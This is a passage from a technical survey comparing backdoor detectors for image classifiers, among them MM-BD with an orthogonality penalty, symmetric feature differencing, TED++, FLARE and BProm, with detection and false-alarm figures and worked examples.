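| *One-to-one* | | | | | | |
| BadNets | 94 → 90 | 10 → 12 | 66 → 96 | 88 | 80 | 84 |
| BadNets, mixed-label | 48 → 66 | 12 → 16 | 40 → 70 | 46 | 56 | 60 |
| Chessboard | 70 → 82 | 100 → 100 | 32 → 78 | 78 | 28 | 86 |
| Chessboard, mixed-label | 42 → 54 | 90 → 100 | 0 → 66 | 46 | 22 | 52 |
| WaNet | 0 → 14 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 20 | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| Bpp | 0 → 8 | 0 → 12 | 0 → 36 | 30 | 54 | 46 |

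With the penalty, MM-BD improved most on attacks it had largely missed without it, such as the mixed-label chessboard. It also raised fewer false alarms, so it didn't find more backdoors just by flagging more networks of every kind. The fall on all-to-one WaNet, from 90% to 88%, amounts to a single trial.

Even with the penalty, MM-BD missed Bpp in almost two thirds of trials and one-to-one WaNet in four fifths. No detector scored more than 24% on one-to-one WaNet.

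The penalty also did little for a detector whose search doesn't cover the kind of change the trigger makes. No fixed patch or additive change can exactly reproduce Bpp's colour reduction, even when the search is kept away from natural features. The penalty can still help despite such a mismatch. Neural Cleanse improved from 26% to 54% on all-to-one WaNet, perhaps because a patch can activate some of the same features as the warping.

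MM-BD with the penalty was the best detector overall, but PT-RED was better on the one-to-one chessboard attacks. UNICORN detected Bpp slightly more often, but it raised false alarms in 48% of clean trials.

BTI-DBF scored 0% on clean networks because it has no rule for declaring a network clean. Yang and colleagues added a rule that reports a backdoor when the most common label's share of the generated images exceeds 1/K, where K is the number of classes. But with ten classes, the most common label always has a share of at least 10%, so this rule flags nearly every network. They also tried requiring a share of 100%. The method then correctly identified the network as clean in 40% of clean trials, but its accuracy on all-to-one BadNets fell from 72% to 12%.

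These figures depend heavily on the added rule. BTI-DBF passed every clean ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 in the earlier comparison by Xu, Liu and colleagues. The scores on attacked networks are easier to interpret, because with the 1/K rule they measure how often BTI-DBF identifies the right class. Its scores of 4% on the label-consistent attack and 6% on Bpp are no better than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time.

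Yang and colleagues point out that UNICORN's developers reported 95% for BadNets at a poisoning rate of 5%, compared with 54% here at 0.1%. The lower poisoning rate probably explains much of the difference, but the 95% also includes results on clean networks, while the 54% counts only cases where the detector identified the right target.

### False alarms on traffic signs and TinyImageNet

The penalty also improved detection on the other two image sets. On GTSRB, MM-BD improved from 52% to 78% on all-to-one BadNets and from 10% to 48% on the chessboard. On TinyImageNet, it improved from 62% to 100% on Bpp, but only from 0% to 28% on IAD.

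False alarms were a larger problem than on CIFAR-10, as the shares of clean trials that each detector passed show.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | 72% → 70% | 62% → 74% | 10% → 28% |
| PT-RED | 62% → 72% | 42% → 66% | 100% → 100% |
| MM-BD | 86% → 96% | 76% → 86% | 78% → 88% |
| UNICORN | 52% | 46% | Not tested |
| BTI-DBF | 0% | 0% | 68% |

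With the penalty, Neural Cleanse found the all-to-one BadNets attack in every trial on TinyImageNet, but it also raised a false alarm in 72% of clean trials. If a defender checked 1,000 networks and 100 of them had this backdoor, Neural Cleanse would flag all 100, plus 648 of the 900 clean ones, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct. MM-BD with the penalty would flag 98 backdoored networks and 108 clean ones, so 48% of its alarms would be correct.

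The outlier rule in Neural Cleanse may be partly responsible. If the mask sizes of untouched classes follow a normal distribution, each class has a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to count as a target. The chance that at least one class does so is about 21% with ten classes and 60% with 40. PT-RED and MM-BD allow for this by raising the fitted share to a power that grows with the number of classes. In their tests of Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face-recognition network, or 1.8%, close to the predicted 2.3%. But the outlier rule can't be the whole explanation, because GTSRB has 43 classes and Neural Cleanse without the penalty raised false alarms there in only 38% of trials.

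BTI-DBF's 68% on TinyImageNet is puzzling. Under the rule Yang and colleagues describe, it should have flagged almost every clean network there too, because at least one of the 40 labels must have a share of 1/40 or more. They may have used a different threshold for this dataset.

### Higher poisoning rates and other networks

Yang and colleagues repeated four of the all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate to check whether the low poisoning rates explain the poor results for the stealthier attacks.

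| Attack | Original rate | MM-BD at the original rate | MM-BD at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaNet | 5% | 90% → 88% | 98% → 96% |
| IAD | 5% | 76% → 84% | 88% → 96% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 30% → 76% | 78% → 100% |
| Bpp | 1% | 0% → 36% | 66% → 88% |

Detection improved for all four, with and without the penalty. The penalty made less difference at 10%, probably because MM-BD already found most of these backdoors without it. The label-consistent result is the least realistic because, at 10%, that attack alters every training image of the target class, so the network never sees an unaltered one.

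They also tried three clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 76% to 94% for Refool, which adds simulated reflections, and from 16% to 56% for Narcissus, which computes a perturbation for its training images. It stayed at 100% for SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern. When several attackers poisoned the same training set with ten triggers, accuracy rose from 90% to 98%.

Results were worse on other architectures: VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT) that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch. A ViT cuts the image into patches and learns which of them to relate to each other, instead of relying mainly on convolutions.

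| Network | BadNets | Mixed-label BadNets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 66% → 96% | 40% → 70% |
| VGG-16 | 68% → 92% | 0% → 36% |
| Vision transformer | 42% → 78% | 0% → 20% |

The penalty still helped considerably, but the detector misses four out of five mixed-label attacks on a vision transformer, which is too many for it to be reliable. The cause is unclear. CSO splits the other networks at their last convolutional layer, but a vision transformer has no obvious equivalent, and Yang and colleagues don't say where they split it. A λ of 400 may also not suit the transformer's logits. They give no results for clean VGG-16 networks or clean vision transformers, so the false-alarm rates for both are unknown.

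### Running time

MM-BD is the fastest of the three base detectors. Wang and colleagues measured average times per CIFAR-10 network on one graphics card of 27 seconds for MM-BD, 308 seconds for Neural Cleanse and 343 seconds for PT-RED. On the full TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, MM-BD took about eight minutes and Neural Cleanse about three hours.

Yang and colleagues describe the extra time for the penalty as modest. This is plausible, because the network already computes the candidate's features to get its logits. The penalty only adds the work of learning one mask per class beforehand and comparing the candidate with a few stored vectors at each step. UNICORN was so slow that they left it out of the TinyImageNet tests.

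### Ten networks per attack

Each figure comes from only ten networks, so the rise in MM-BD's detection rate from 66% to 96% on one-to-one BadNets could come from just three networks that it missed without the penalty and found with it. If the penalty had no effect and networks changed in either direction at random, three changes would all be improvements one time in eight. The false-alarm rates are no more certain, since MM-BD's fell by exactly ten percentage points on each image set, which could be one clean network each time.

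The overall pattern is much stronger evidence. The main tests cover 50 attack settings, counting each attack on each image set separately, and each setting has its own ten networks.

| Detector | Higher with the penalty | Unchanged | Lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| PT-RED | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| MM-BD | 43 | 6 | 1 |

Chance is very unlikely to produce such a one-sided result for three different detectors. All the falls were small, at most six percentage points. The penalty therefore probably helps, although how much it helps on any particular attack is uncertain.

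The comparison with other methods is weaker because Yang and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves. Miller and Kesidis, two of the three researchers behind the penalty, had also helped develop PT-RED and MM-BD, so UNICORN and BTI-DBF are the baselines most likely to have had poor settings.

Even the same group's results can differ a lot between papers. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both tested a one-to-one Blend attack on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 pattern, a mixing ratio of 0.2 and a poisoning rate of about 2%. In the earlier paper, MM-BD scored 87% and Neural Cleanse 37%, but in the later one, MM-BD scored 52% and Neural Cleanse 60%. In the later tests, the attack worked on 91% of images instead of 96%, and the networks trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 60. It isn't known whether these differences explain the change in ranking. Comparing a detector with and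 without the penalty avoids much of this problem, because both versions run on the same networks.

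## Symmetric feature differencing: comparing a suspected trigger with natural class differences

The orthogonality penalty keeps a detector's search away from the target class's natural features. Another approach checks the trigger after the search and dismisses it if it consists of features that already distinguish the source class from the target class. This is meant to prevent a common false alarm, in which trigger inversion finds a small patch that works on a clean network because it looks like part of the target class.

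*Ex-Ray* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean ImageNet network. A 25×25-pixel patch in the corner of hummingbird photographs made the network classify 78% of them as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch looks something like a junco's eyes and beak. It is a natural trigger, which means it works even though nobody planted it.

### How common natural triggers are

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 networks downloaded from the internet (40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two that analyse code). They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every network. In a VGG16 network for ImageNet, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. They compared it with an injected patch that covered 4.6%. A detector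 that looks for unusually small patches could therefore rate the clean network as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

On the same networks, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural triggers. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which uses the behaviour of individual neurons to choose likely target classes before it searches for a patch, found 53. The best existing detector found 65. These detectors found only patches, while Tao and colleagues also searched for filters, warps and blended patterns, which partly explains why they found more. They tried only a few target classes per image classifier, so their 315 is not a complete count.

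Natural triggers are easier to find for some kinds of image change than for others. On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best patches worked on an average of 88.31% of images, but the best WaNet-style warps worked on only 31.50%. Replacing half of the picture with part of another image worked 99.95% of the time, which is unsurprising because the change is so large that it is arguably not a trigger.

The training data seems to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues computed triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers also worked on more than 70% of images in these other networks. If different networks learn the same exploitable features from the same images, a few clean images may be enough to recognise those features.

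Whether a natural trigger is a false alarm depends on the defender's goal. Tao and colleagues consider natural triggers as dangerous as injected ones, because an attacker can exploit both. But a defender checking whether somebody tampered with the network needs to tell them apart. This was the task in TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which teams received networks that classified synthetic traffic signs and had to decide which contained backdoors.

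In the competition's second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean training networks had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from injected ones. One of these networks had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch resembling that symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) hypothesizes more broadly that a detector's false-alarm rate correlates with such natural vulnerabilities.

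A stricter size limit can't solve the problem because the injected polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

### Exchanging features in both directions

Liu and colleagues' method, symmetric feature differencing, starts with a trigger that another detector has found for a particular source and target class. The same team published a revised version in 2022 as *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*. It has three steps:

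1. Find the smallest set of features that distinguishes clean source images from clean target images.
2. Add the suspected trigger to the source images, and find the smallest set of features that distinguishes them from the unaltered ones.
3. Compare the two sets.

Each feature is a whole feature map, a grid that shows where in the image a convolutional layer detects a certain pattern. A layer produces many such maps, and a mask M has one entry for each. An entry of 1 swaps that map between the two images, 0 leaves each image with its own, and a value in between mixes the two maps.

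For a source image xₛ and a target image xₜ, the mask must satisfy two conditions:

c(h(xₛ) ⊙ M + h(xₜ) ⊙ (1 − M)) = source class

c(h(xₛ) ⊙ (1 − M) + h(xₜ) ⊙ M) = target class

In the first line, the target image receives the selected features of the source image and must then be classified as the source class. The second line requires the reverse. UNICORN's feature test also combines the features of two images, but only in one direction.

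Among all masks that satisfy both conditions, the method looks for the one with the smallest sum |M|. It does this by minimising

|M| + w₁L₁ + w₂L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the cross-entropies for the two required classes. Each weight w is large while its cross-entropy is above 0.1, which corresponds to a probability below about 90%, and small otherwise. The search therefore concentrates on meeting the conditions first and on shrinking the mask afterwards. It starts with a mask of all ones, which exchanges everything and so meets both conditions if the network classifies the original images correctly.

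With ten images per class, there are 100 possible pairs. To save time, the method pairs the images at random, using each once, and sums the loss over the ten pairs. In the second step, it pairs each source image with its own altered version.

Let M₁ be the mask for the natural class difference and M₂ the mask for the trigger. The method judges the trigger natural if

|min(M₁, M₂)| > 0.8 × min(|M₁|, |M₂|)

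The entry-by-entry minimum on the left measures how much the masks overlap, and the right side is the sum of the smaller mask. A trigger can therefore count as natural even if it uses only some of the features that distinguish the classes.

Random pairing and a small clean set can produce different masks even when the trigger is natural. A second test therefore checks whether the masks are interchangeable. The method also judges the trigger natural if M₂ exchanges the classifications of clean source and target images and M₁ exchanges those of source images with and without the trigger. Each exchange must succeed on more than 80% of images in both directions.

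The network is classified as clean only if all its suspected triggers are judged natural. ABS produced an average of 8.5 triggers per TrojAI network, so even a small chance of misjudging a natural trigger can cause many false alarms.

### An example with four feature maps

We can extend the dog-and-truck network with a fourth feature, grass, which affects neither logit. In the backdoored network, the "dog" logit is still 2 × fur + 3 × patch, and the "truck" logit is still 2 × wheels. In a clean network, the patch has no effect. Each feature map is a single number, and the masks contain only zeros and ones.

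| Image | Fur | Wheels | Patch | Grass | "Dog" logit | "Truck" logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean dog | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Clean truck | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Truck with the attacker's patch | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Truck with a trigger that adds fur | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Truck with a trigger that hides the wheels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When only the fur is exchanged between the clean dog and the clean truck, the network classifies the truck as a dog, by 6 to 4, but still classifies the dog as a dog, by 2 to 0. Exchanging only the wheels also changes the truck's classification but not the dog's. Exchanging both features changes both classifications, so the natural mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). The mask excludes grass because the network doesn't use it, even though grass differs between the images as much as wheels do.

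The mask for the attacker's patch is (0, 0, 1, 0). Its overlap with the natural mask is 0, so the method classifies the trigger as injected. The other two triggers, which also work on a clean network, have masks (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Each has an overlap of 1 with the natural mask. The smaller mask sum is also 1, so the overlap exceeds 0.8 times that sum and the method classifies both triggers as natural.

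The example also shows why the exchange has to work in both directions. If we required only that the truck become a dog, fur alone would be enough, and the natural mask could be (1, 0, 0, 0). This mask would not overlap with the mask of the trigger that hides the wheels, so the clean network would cause a false alarm.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed backdoors

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the triggers that ABS found in the TrojAI training networks and in 24 ImageNet networks. The attacks on the TrojAI networks used either coloured polygons or photo filters. The table shows how many networks the detector flagged before and after the comparison of masks.

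| Networks and trigger | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| Round 2, filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
| Round 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| Round 3, filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
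| ImageNet, patch | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

The comparison removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms, but also up to 30% of the correct detections. The number of missed filter backdoors in round 3 rose from 39 to 103, out of 252, so Liu and colleagues understate the increase in missed backdoors when they call it small.

The accuracy figures also favour a method that removes false alarms, because each test contains more clean networks than backdoored ones. For the round 3 filters, accuracy rose from 53% to 81%. If we give clean and backdoored networks equal weight, it still rose from 59% to 76%.

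Liu and colleagues had also set ABS to accept large patches so that it would miss few backdoors and return many natural triggers, which made false alarms more of a problem than they might be in ordinary use. The competition's test networks give better evidence, because IARPA ran the evaluation on its own server and the team could tune their settings only on the training networks. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.736 to 0.892 in round 2, from 0.822 to 0.900 in round 3 and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round 4. The combined detector ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3.

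The method also reduced false alarms from Neural Cleanse, but lost more correct detections. In a test on round 2 networks with polygon triggers, Neural Cleanse alone flagged 180 of 252 backdoored networks and 332 of 552 clean ones. Adding the comparison reduced these counts to 127 and 73, leaving about half of the backdoors undetected. The comparison cannot recover a backdoor that the original search missed. If the search finds only a natural trigger in a backdoored network, the comparison may discard that trigger and pass the network as clean.

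For large triggers, the comparison can reduce both missed backdoors and false alarms. A composite attack uses objects from other classes as its trigger, so that a network might classify a picture containing both a car and an aeroplane as a bird. On CIFAR-10, ABS alone found 16 of 20 such backdoors and wrongly flagged 13 of 20 clean networks. With the comparison, it found 17 and wrongly flagged 3. ABS could find more backdoors because the comparison allowed Liu and colleagues to let it search for patches covering up to half the image, which would otherwise have caused too many false alarms.

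### Which parts of the method matter

Liu and colleagues compared the full method, which exchanges features in both directions, with a version that only copies them from target images to source images. In the round 4 polygon test, the one-way version flagged 82 clean networks, compared with 53 for the full method, and found two more backdoors. This fits the explanation in the dog-and-truck example. In the round 2 polygon test, both versions flagged 19 clean networks, but the full method found 198 backdoors and the one-way version found 157. Exchanging features in both directions therefore helps, but not always by reducing false alarms.

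A simpler method measures the distance between the features of triggered source images and those of clean target images. In the round 2 polygon test, it found 188 backdoors and wrongly flagged 93 clean networks, while the full method found 198 and wrongly flagged 19. The distance includes features like grass, which differ between images but don't affect the classification.

The second test, in which the masks exchange roles, also prevented some false alarms. Without it, the method would have flagged 71 clean networks instead of 32 in the round 2 filter test, and found 216 backdoors instead of 204.

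The choice of layer had a larger effect. The standard setting is the second-to-last convolutional layer. For the round 2 polygons, using the last layer reduced false alarms from 19 to 6 but detections from 198 to 141. Using a middle layer raised false alarms to 54 and detections to 215. The overlap threshold mattered less, and accuracy on these networks stayed between 83% and 89% for thresholds from 0.7 to 0.95.

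The comparison took about 95 seconds per TrojAI network, in addition to the 337 seconds that ABS needed.

### Natural triggers outside the class difference

The method assumes that a natural trigger uses features that distinguish the source class from the target class. But suppose a clean network gives a striped pattern a weight of 3 for "dog", although neither the clean dog nor the clean truck has stripes. Replacing "patch" with "stripes" in the example changes none of the numbers, so the trigger's mask is again (0, 0, 1, 0) and the method wrongly reports a backdoor. Comparing the two masks cannot distinguish this case from a real attack.

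Liu and colleagues found a similar failure in a clean TrojAI network. Its source and target signs were so alike, even in their central symbols, that a small, arbitrary change could turn one into the other. The patch ABS found didn't resemble anything that distinguished the signs, so symmetric feature differencing wrongly judged it to be an injected trigger.

### Injected triggers made of natural features

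The method makes the reverse error when an attacker chooses a trigger that adds fur. This trigger has the mask (1, 0, 0, 0), the same as the natural fur trigger, so the method classifies the backdoored network as clean. In one backdoored TrojAI network, the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white. The attacker's trigger was a red polygon, and the method classified it as natural.

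Liu and colleagues also tested this by cutting triggers out of dog pictures and using them to plant backdoors for the class "dog" in CIFAR-10 networks, ten for each trigger size. The table also shows how often each trigger already worked on clean networks.

| Trigger size in pixels | Success on clean networks | Backdoored networks detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 39% | 10 of 10 |
| 120 | 56% | 10 of 10 |
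| 160 | 63% | 8 of 10 |
| 200 | 70% | 5 of 10 |

They argue that the largest trigger is hardly a meaningful attack, because it covers about a fifth of the image and works on most pictures without any poisoning. This is reasonable, but an attacker might still poison the training data to make such a trigger more reliable. The detection of the smaller triggers is encouraging. Even when a trigger comes from a dog picture, training may teach the network to respond to details that other dog pictures don't share.

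In another attack, the trigger was an ordinary 8×8 patch, but the attacker trained the network to give triggered images feature statistics similar to those of clean target images. The detector still found the backdoor at every attack strength the researchers tested, though its false-alarm rate on 20 clean networks rose from 0% to 65%. The attack can't have changed the clean networks, so the researchers presumably loosened the detector's settings to keep finding the backdoor.

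Liu and colleagues dismiss the strongest version because it lowered the network's accuracy on clean images too much, to 82%, compared with 89% for the weakest. An intermediate version is harder to dismiss because it kept accuracy at 86% and succeeded on 94% of triggered images, while the detector wrongly flagged 35% of clean networks.

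## TED++, FLARE and BProm: describing a class's features without a mask

Any feature-by-feature comparison is harder when an attacker gives triggered images nearly the same features as the target class. A detector can instead measure how far an image's whole feature vector lies from those of clean images. This needs no mask, but it requires a good description of where a class's natural features lie.

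### Why a flat span can describe a class badly

Suppose one feature responds to a dog's face from the front and another to its profile. As the dog turns its head, the feature vector moves along a quarter circle from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The feature vectors of any two of these pictures span the whole plane, including (0, 0), which has no dog features, and (−30, 50), which no photograph of a dog would produce. A trigger could move an image's features anywhere in the plane without leaving the span. The masked class subspace in CSO is also flat.

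*TED++* assumes that the features of a class at each layer lie close to a curved surface, or submanifold, with far fewer dimensions than the feature space. In the example, the surface is the quarter circle. The points within a certain distance of the surface form a tube around it. A feature vector outside the tube is suspicious even if it lies in the span.

TED++ supports this assumption with plots of CIFAR-10 features at four layers of a backdoored ResNet18. Images with the trigger start among the clean ones, leave the tube in the middle layers, and then mix with the clean ones again. The plots illustrate the assumption but don't prove it, because reducing many features to two dimensions can distort distances.

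### From ranks to tubes

TED++ extends TED, a detector that Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. Both check each incoming image.

At each layer, TED sorts all the defender's clean images by their distance from the image being tested. If the network classifies that image as "dog", its rank at that layer is the position of the first dog in the list, so a rank of 1 means that the nearest clean image is a dog. In the deeper layers, a real dog's neighbours are mostly other dogs. A patched truck starts among the trucks and moves towards the dogs later, so its ranks should change in an unusual way from layer to layer.

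Mo and colleagues used ranks because they had built an attack, SSDT, that defeats detectors based on distances between features. In SSDT, the attacker controls the entire training process, makes the model misclassify images from only one source class, and computes a new trigger for each image.

But ranks ignore how far away the neighbours are. If the nearest dog is at a distance of 50 and the nearest truck at 51, the rank is 1, even if clean dogs are normally within 5 of each other. This can easily happen with thousands of features, because the distances from an unusual point to all the clean images tend to be similar. TED++ therefore adds a check on the distance. For each image, it does the following:

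1. At each layer, compute the image's rank as in TED.
2. Find the nearest clean image of the predicted class, and set the tube's radius to the largest distance between that clean image and its own nearest neighbours.
3. If the incoming image is farther from that clean image than the radius, replace its rank with the worst possible one, which is the total number of clean images.
4. Combine the ranks from all layers into a sequence, and flag the image if the sequence differs too much from those of clean images.

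The defender doesn't know the true curved surface, so in practice the tube consists of balls around the clean images. With five clean images per class, the radius depends on three neighbours.

The last step uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the clean sequences vary most. It then approximates any new sequence as the average clean sequence plus a movement along those directions. The detection score is the squared distance between the sequence and its approximation. The defender sets the threshold to keep false alarms low on the clean images.

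The paper defines the radius inconsistently. The steps above follow its discussion of the settings, but its formula uses distances among the incoming image's nearest neighbours in each class and takes the largest value over all classes. With two clean images per class, the formula would use only one neighbour from each class, so the radius would be zero and practically every image would be outside the tube. The results for two images per class therefore presumably come from a different version.

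### A patched truck at three layers

Suppose a defender has five clean images of dogs and five of trucks, and the network classifies a patched image of a truck as a dog. The distances in this table are invented.

| Layer | Nearest truck | Nearest dog | Trucks closer than that dog | Tube radius | Rank in TED | Rank in TED++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
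| Middle | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Late | 12 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

At the early layer, three trucks are closer than the nearest dog, so the rank is 4. The nearest dog is within the radius, so TED++ keeps this rank. At the middle layer, the patched truck is far from everything but slightly closer to a dog than to any truck, so TED gives it the best possible rank. TED++ changes this to 10 because the distance to that dog is 9, which exceeds the radius of 5. At the late layer, the patched truck is among the dogs.

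Suppose the ranks of clean images vary between 1 and 5 at the early layer and are always 1 at the other two. PCA then needs only one direction, which changes the early rank and leaves the others at 1. This direction can reproduce TED's sequence (4, 1, 1), so the score is 0 and TED misses the trigger. The closest it can get to the TED++ sequence (4, 10, 1) is (4, 1, 1), which is off by 9 in the second rank, so the score is 9² = 81.

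This works only if the tube fits the clean images well. If clean images often fell outside it at the middle layer, their ranks there would jump between 1 and 10. PCA would treat such jumps as normal, and the patched truck would no longer stand out.

Like the simple feature distance that Liu and colleagues tested, the distance in TED++ includes features that don't affect the classification, such as grass. TED++ partly allows for this, because varied backgrounds also increase the distances between clean dog images, which increases the radius.

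### Detection with five clean images per class

*TED++* compares the two detectors on nine attacks against ResNet18 networks. Besides SSDT, the attacks include Trojan, which uses a fixed trigger, and TaCT, which also uses a fixed trigger but redirects only images from certain source classes. Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend add triggered images with correct labels to make the features of poisoned and clean images harder to separate.

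The table gives the area under the ROC curve for TED (left) and TED++ (right) with five clean images per class. This area is the probability that a random triggered image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.94 |
| Blend | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Ada-Patch | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 1.00 |
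| Ada-Blend | 0.62 → 0.93 | 0.74 → 0.97 |
| WaNet | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Trojan | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.89 → 0.95 |
| IAD | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 0.98 |
| TaCT | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.84 → 0.92 |
| SSDT | 0.92 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| Average | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.96 |

TED++ improves on TED most against Ada-Blend, Trojan and TaCT, the attacks where TED was weakest. It does worse than TED against Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10, and against BadNets and SSDT on GTSRB. A poorly estimated tube could explain some of these results, since with 20 clean images per class TED++ does better than TED in every case except SSDT. On GTSRB, TED detects SSDT better than TED++ however many images the defender has.

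The smaller differences may also be noise. On CIFAR-10, TED's score for WaNet rose from 0.76 with ten clean images per class to 0.97 with five, and there is no good reason why fewer images should help that much.

The averages are more convincing. With only two clean images per class, TED's average falls to 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on GTSRB, while TED++ still averages 0.95 and 0.88. Against Blend on GTSRB, TED scores 0.14 in this setting, so it usually rates clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones.

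TED++ isn't always the best choice, though. IBD-PSC, a detector that amplifies values inside the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same, beats it on five of the nine CIFAR-10 attacks. IBD-PSC also does better on three of the four TinyImageNet attacks, but it fails on SSDT, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.79 for TED++. The claimed gain of up to 14% over the next-best method compares TED++ with IBD-PSC on GTSRB, but TED was second there, and the gain over TED was under 6%.

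A defender may also lack clean images for some classes. If the predicted class is missing, TED++ uses the most probable class for which it has images. When 40% of classes were missing, the average fell from 0.97 to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.87 on GTSRB. This could fail badly if the missing class is the attacker's target. For example, if the target is "dog" and the defender has no dog images, the network's next choice for a patched truck may well be "truck". TED++ would then compare the patched image with clean truck images, which it probably resembles.

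*TED++* argues that a poisoned image always takes a different path through the network than a clean one. Its results support this for the nine attacks, but none of them was designed to keep triggered images inside the tube. Another successor to TED, *TED-LaST* (2025), warns that attackers can defeat TED by adapting how features change from layer to layer. An attacker who controls training could similarly add a penalty for triggered images that leave the tube, although this might weaken the backdoor or reduce accuracy on clean images.

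### FLARE: splitting the training set

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that the best layer for separating triggered from clean images depends on the attack. In plots of CIFAR-10 training images' features at several layers, an all-to-all BadNets attack, which relabels each poisoned image as the next class in the list, left the poisoned images more clearly separated at early and middle layers than at later ones. For the all-to-all version of WaNet, most layers showed no clear separation. This is a problem for any detector that uses only one layer, including those that split the network at its last convolutional layer.

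FLARE examines a training set that may contain poisoned images. It trains a network on the whole set. Then, for each image, it records how unusual the most extreme value in each feature map is, combines these numbers from all layers, and compresses them into a shorter vector.

FLARE next looks for two clusters. The last layers tend to split clean images by class, which would produce too many clusters, so FLARE leaves out these layers one at a time until the larger cluster no longer splits. It then labels the more stable of the two clusters as poisoned, because the images in it share a trigger while clean images vary. In one test, FLARE wrongly removed 20.15% of clean images when it included the last layers and 0% when it left them out.

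On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. FLARE found at least 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of them, and 80.52% in the other, a WaNet attack that gave poisoned images random wrong labels. It wrongly removed at most 0.27% of clean images.

Against Ada-Patch, FLARE found 92.10% of the poisoned images. With 10% of the training set poisoned, or 5,000 images, about 395 would remain, and Yang and colleagues needed only 50 for their BadNets attack. Leftover images don't always matter, since retraining after the WaNet attack with random labels produced a network on which the trigger had almost no effect. FLARE also worked at a 2% poisoning rate in tests of five attacks, but a 0.1% rate would leave a much smaller cluster to find.

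### BProm: testing a network through its outputs

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces BProm, a detector for networks that a defender can query but not inspect. BProm tries to reuse the suspicious network for a different set of images through a technique called visual prompting. It shrinks each new image, surrounds it with a border of adjustable pixels, and searches for a border that makes the network classify the new images correctly.

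The idea is that a backdoor distorts how the network arranges the classes. The trigger should be able to move an image from any class to the target class, so the target's region of the feature space borders all the others. The classes of the new images then fit the network's classes less well, and accuracy falls. Huang and colleagues call these regions class subspaces, but they don't mean linear spans. In their tests on CIFAR-10 networks with a Blend backdoor, accuracy on the new images was 53% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 40% at 20%.

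Low accuracy alone could also mean that the new images are a poor match, so BProm learns from examples to recognize backdoored networks. The defender trains 20 small networks, ten clean and ten with a BadNets backdoor, and finds a border for each. A second classifier then learns to use the probabilities these networks output for the new images to tell the two groups apart. The preparation takes about five hours for ResNet18.

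BProm's area under the ROC curve averaged 1.00 over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on GTSRB, although its example networks contained only BadNets backdoors. These results are hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, which varied the poisoning rate. BProm detected Blend perfectly in the main test, at a rate of 0.3%, but scored only 0.61 in the other test at 5%, a rate at which the attack worked on over 99% of images. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that BProm struggles with all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger doesn't make any single class border on all the others.

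### Inner layers, training data or outputs

The three methods suit defenders in different situations.

| Method | Access it needs | Clean images it needs | What it checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TED++ | All inner layers | At least two per class, or a substitute for missing classes | Each incoming image |
| FLARE | The training set and control over training | None | Each training image |
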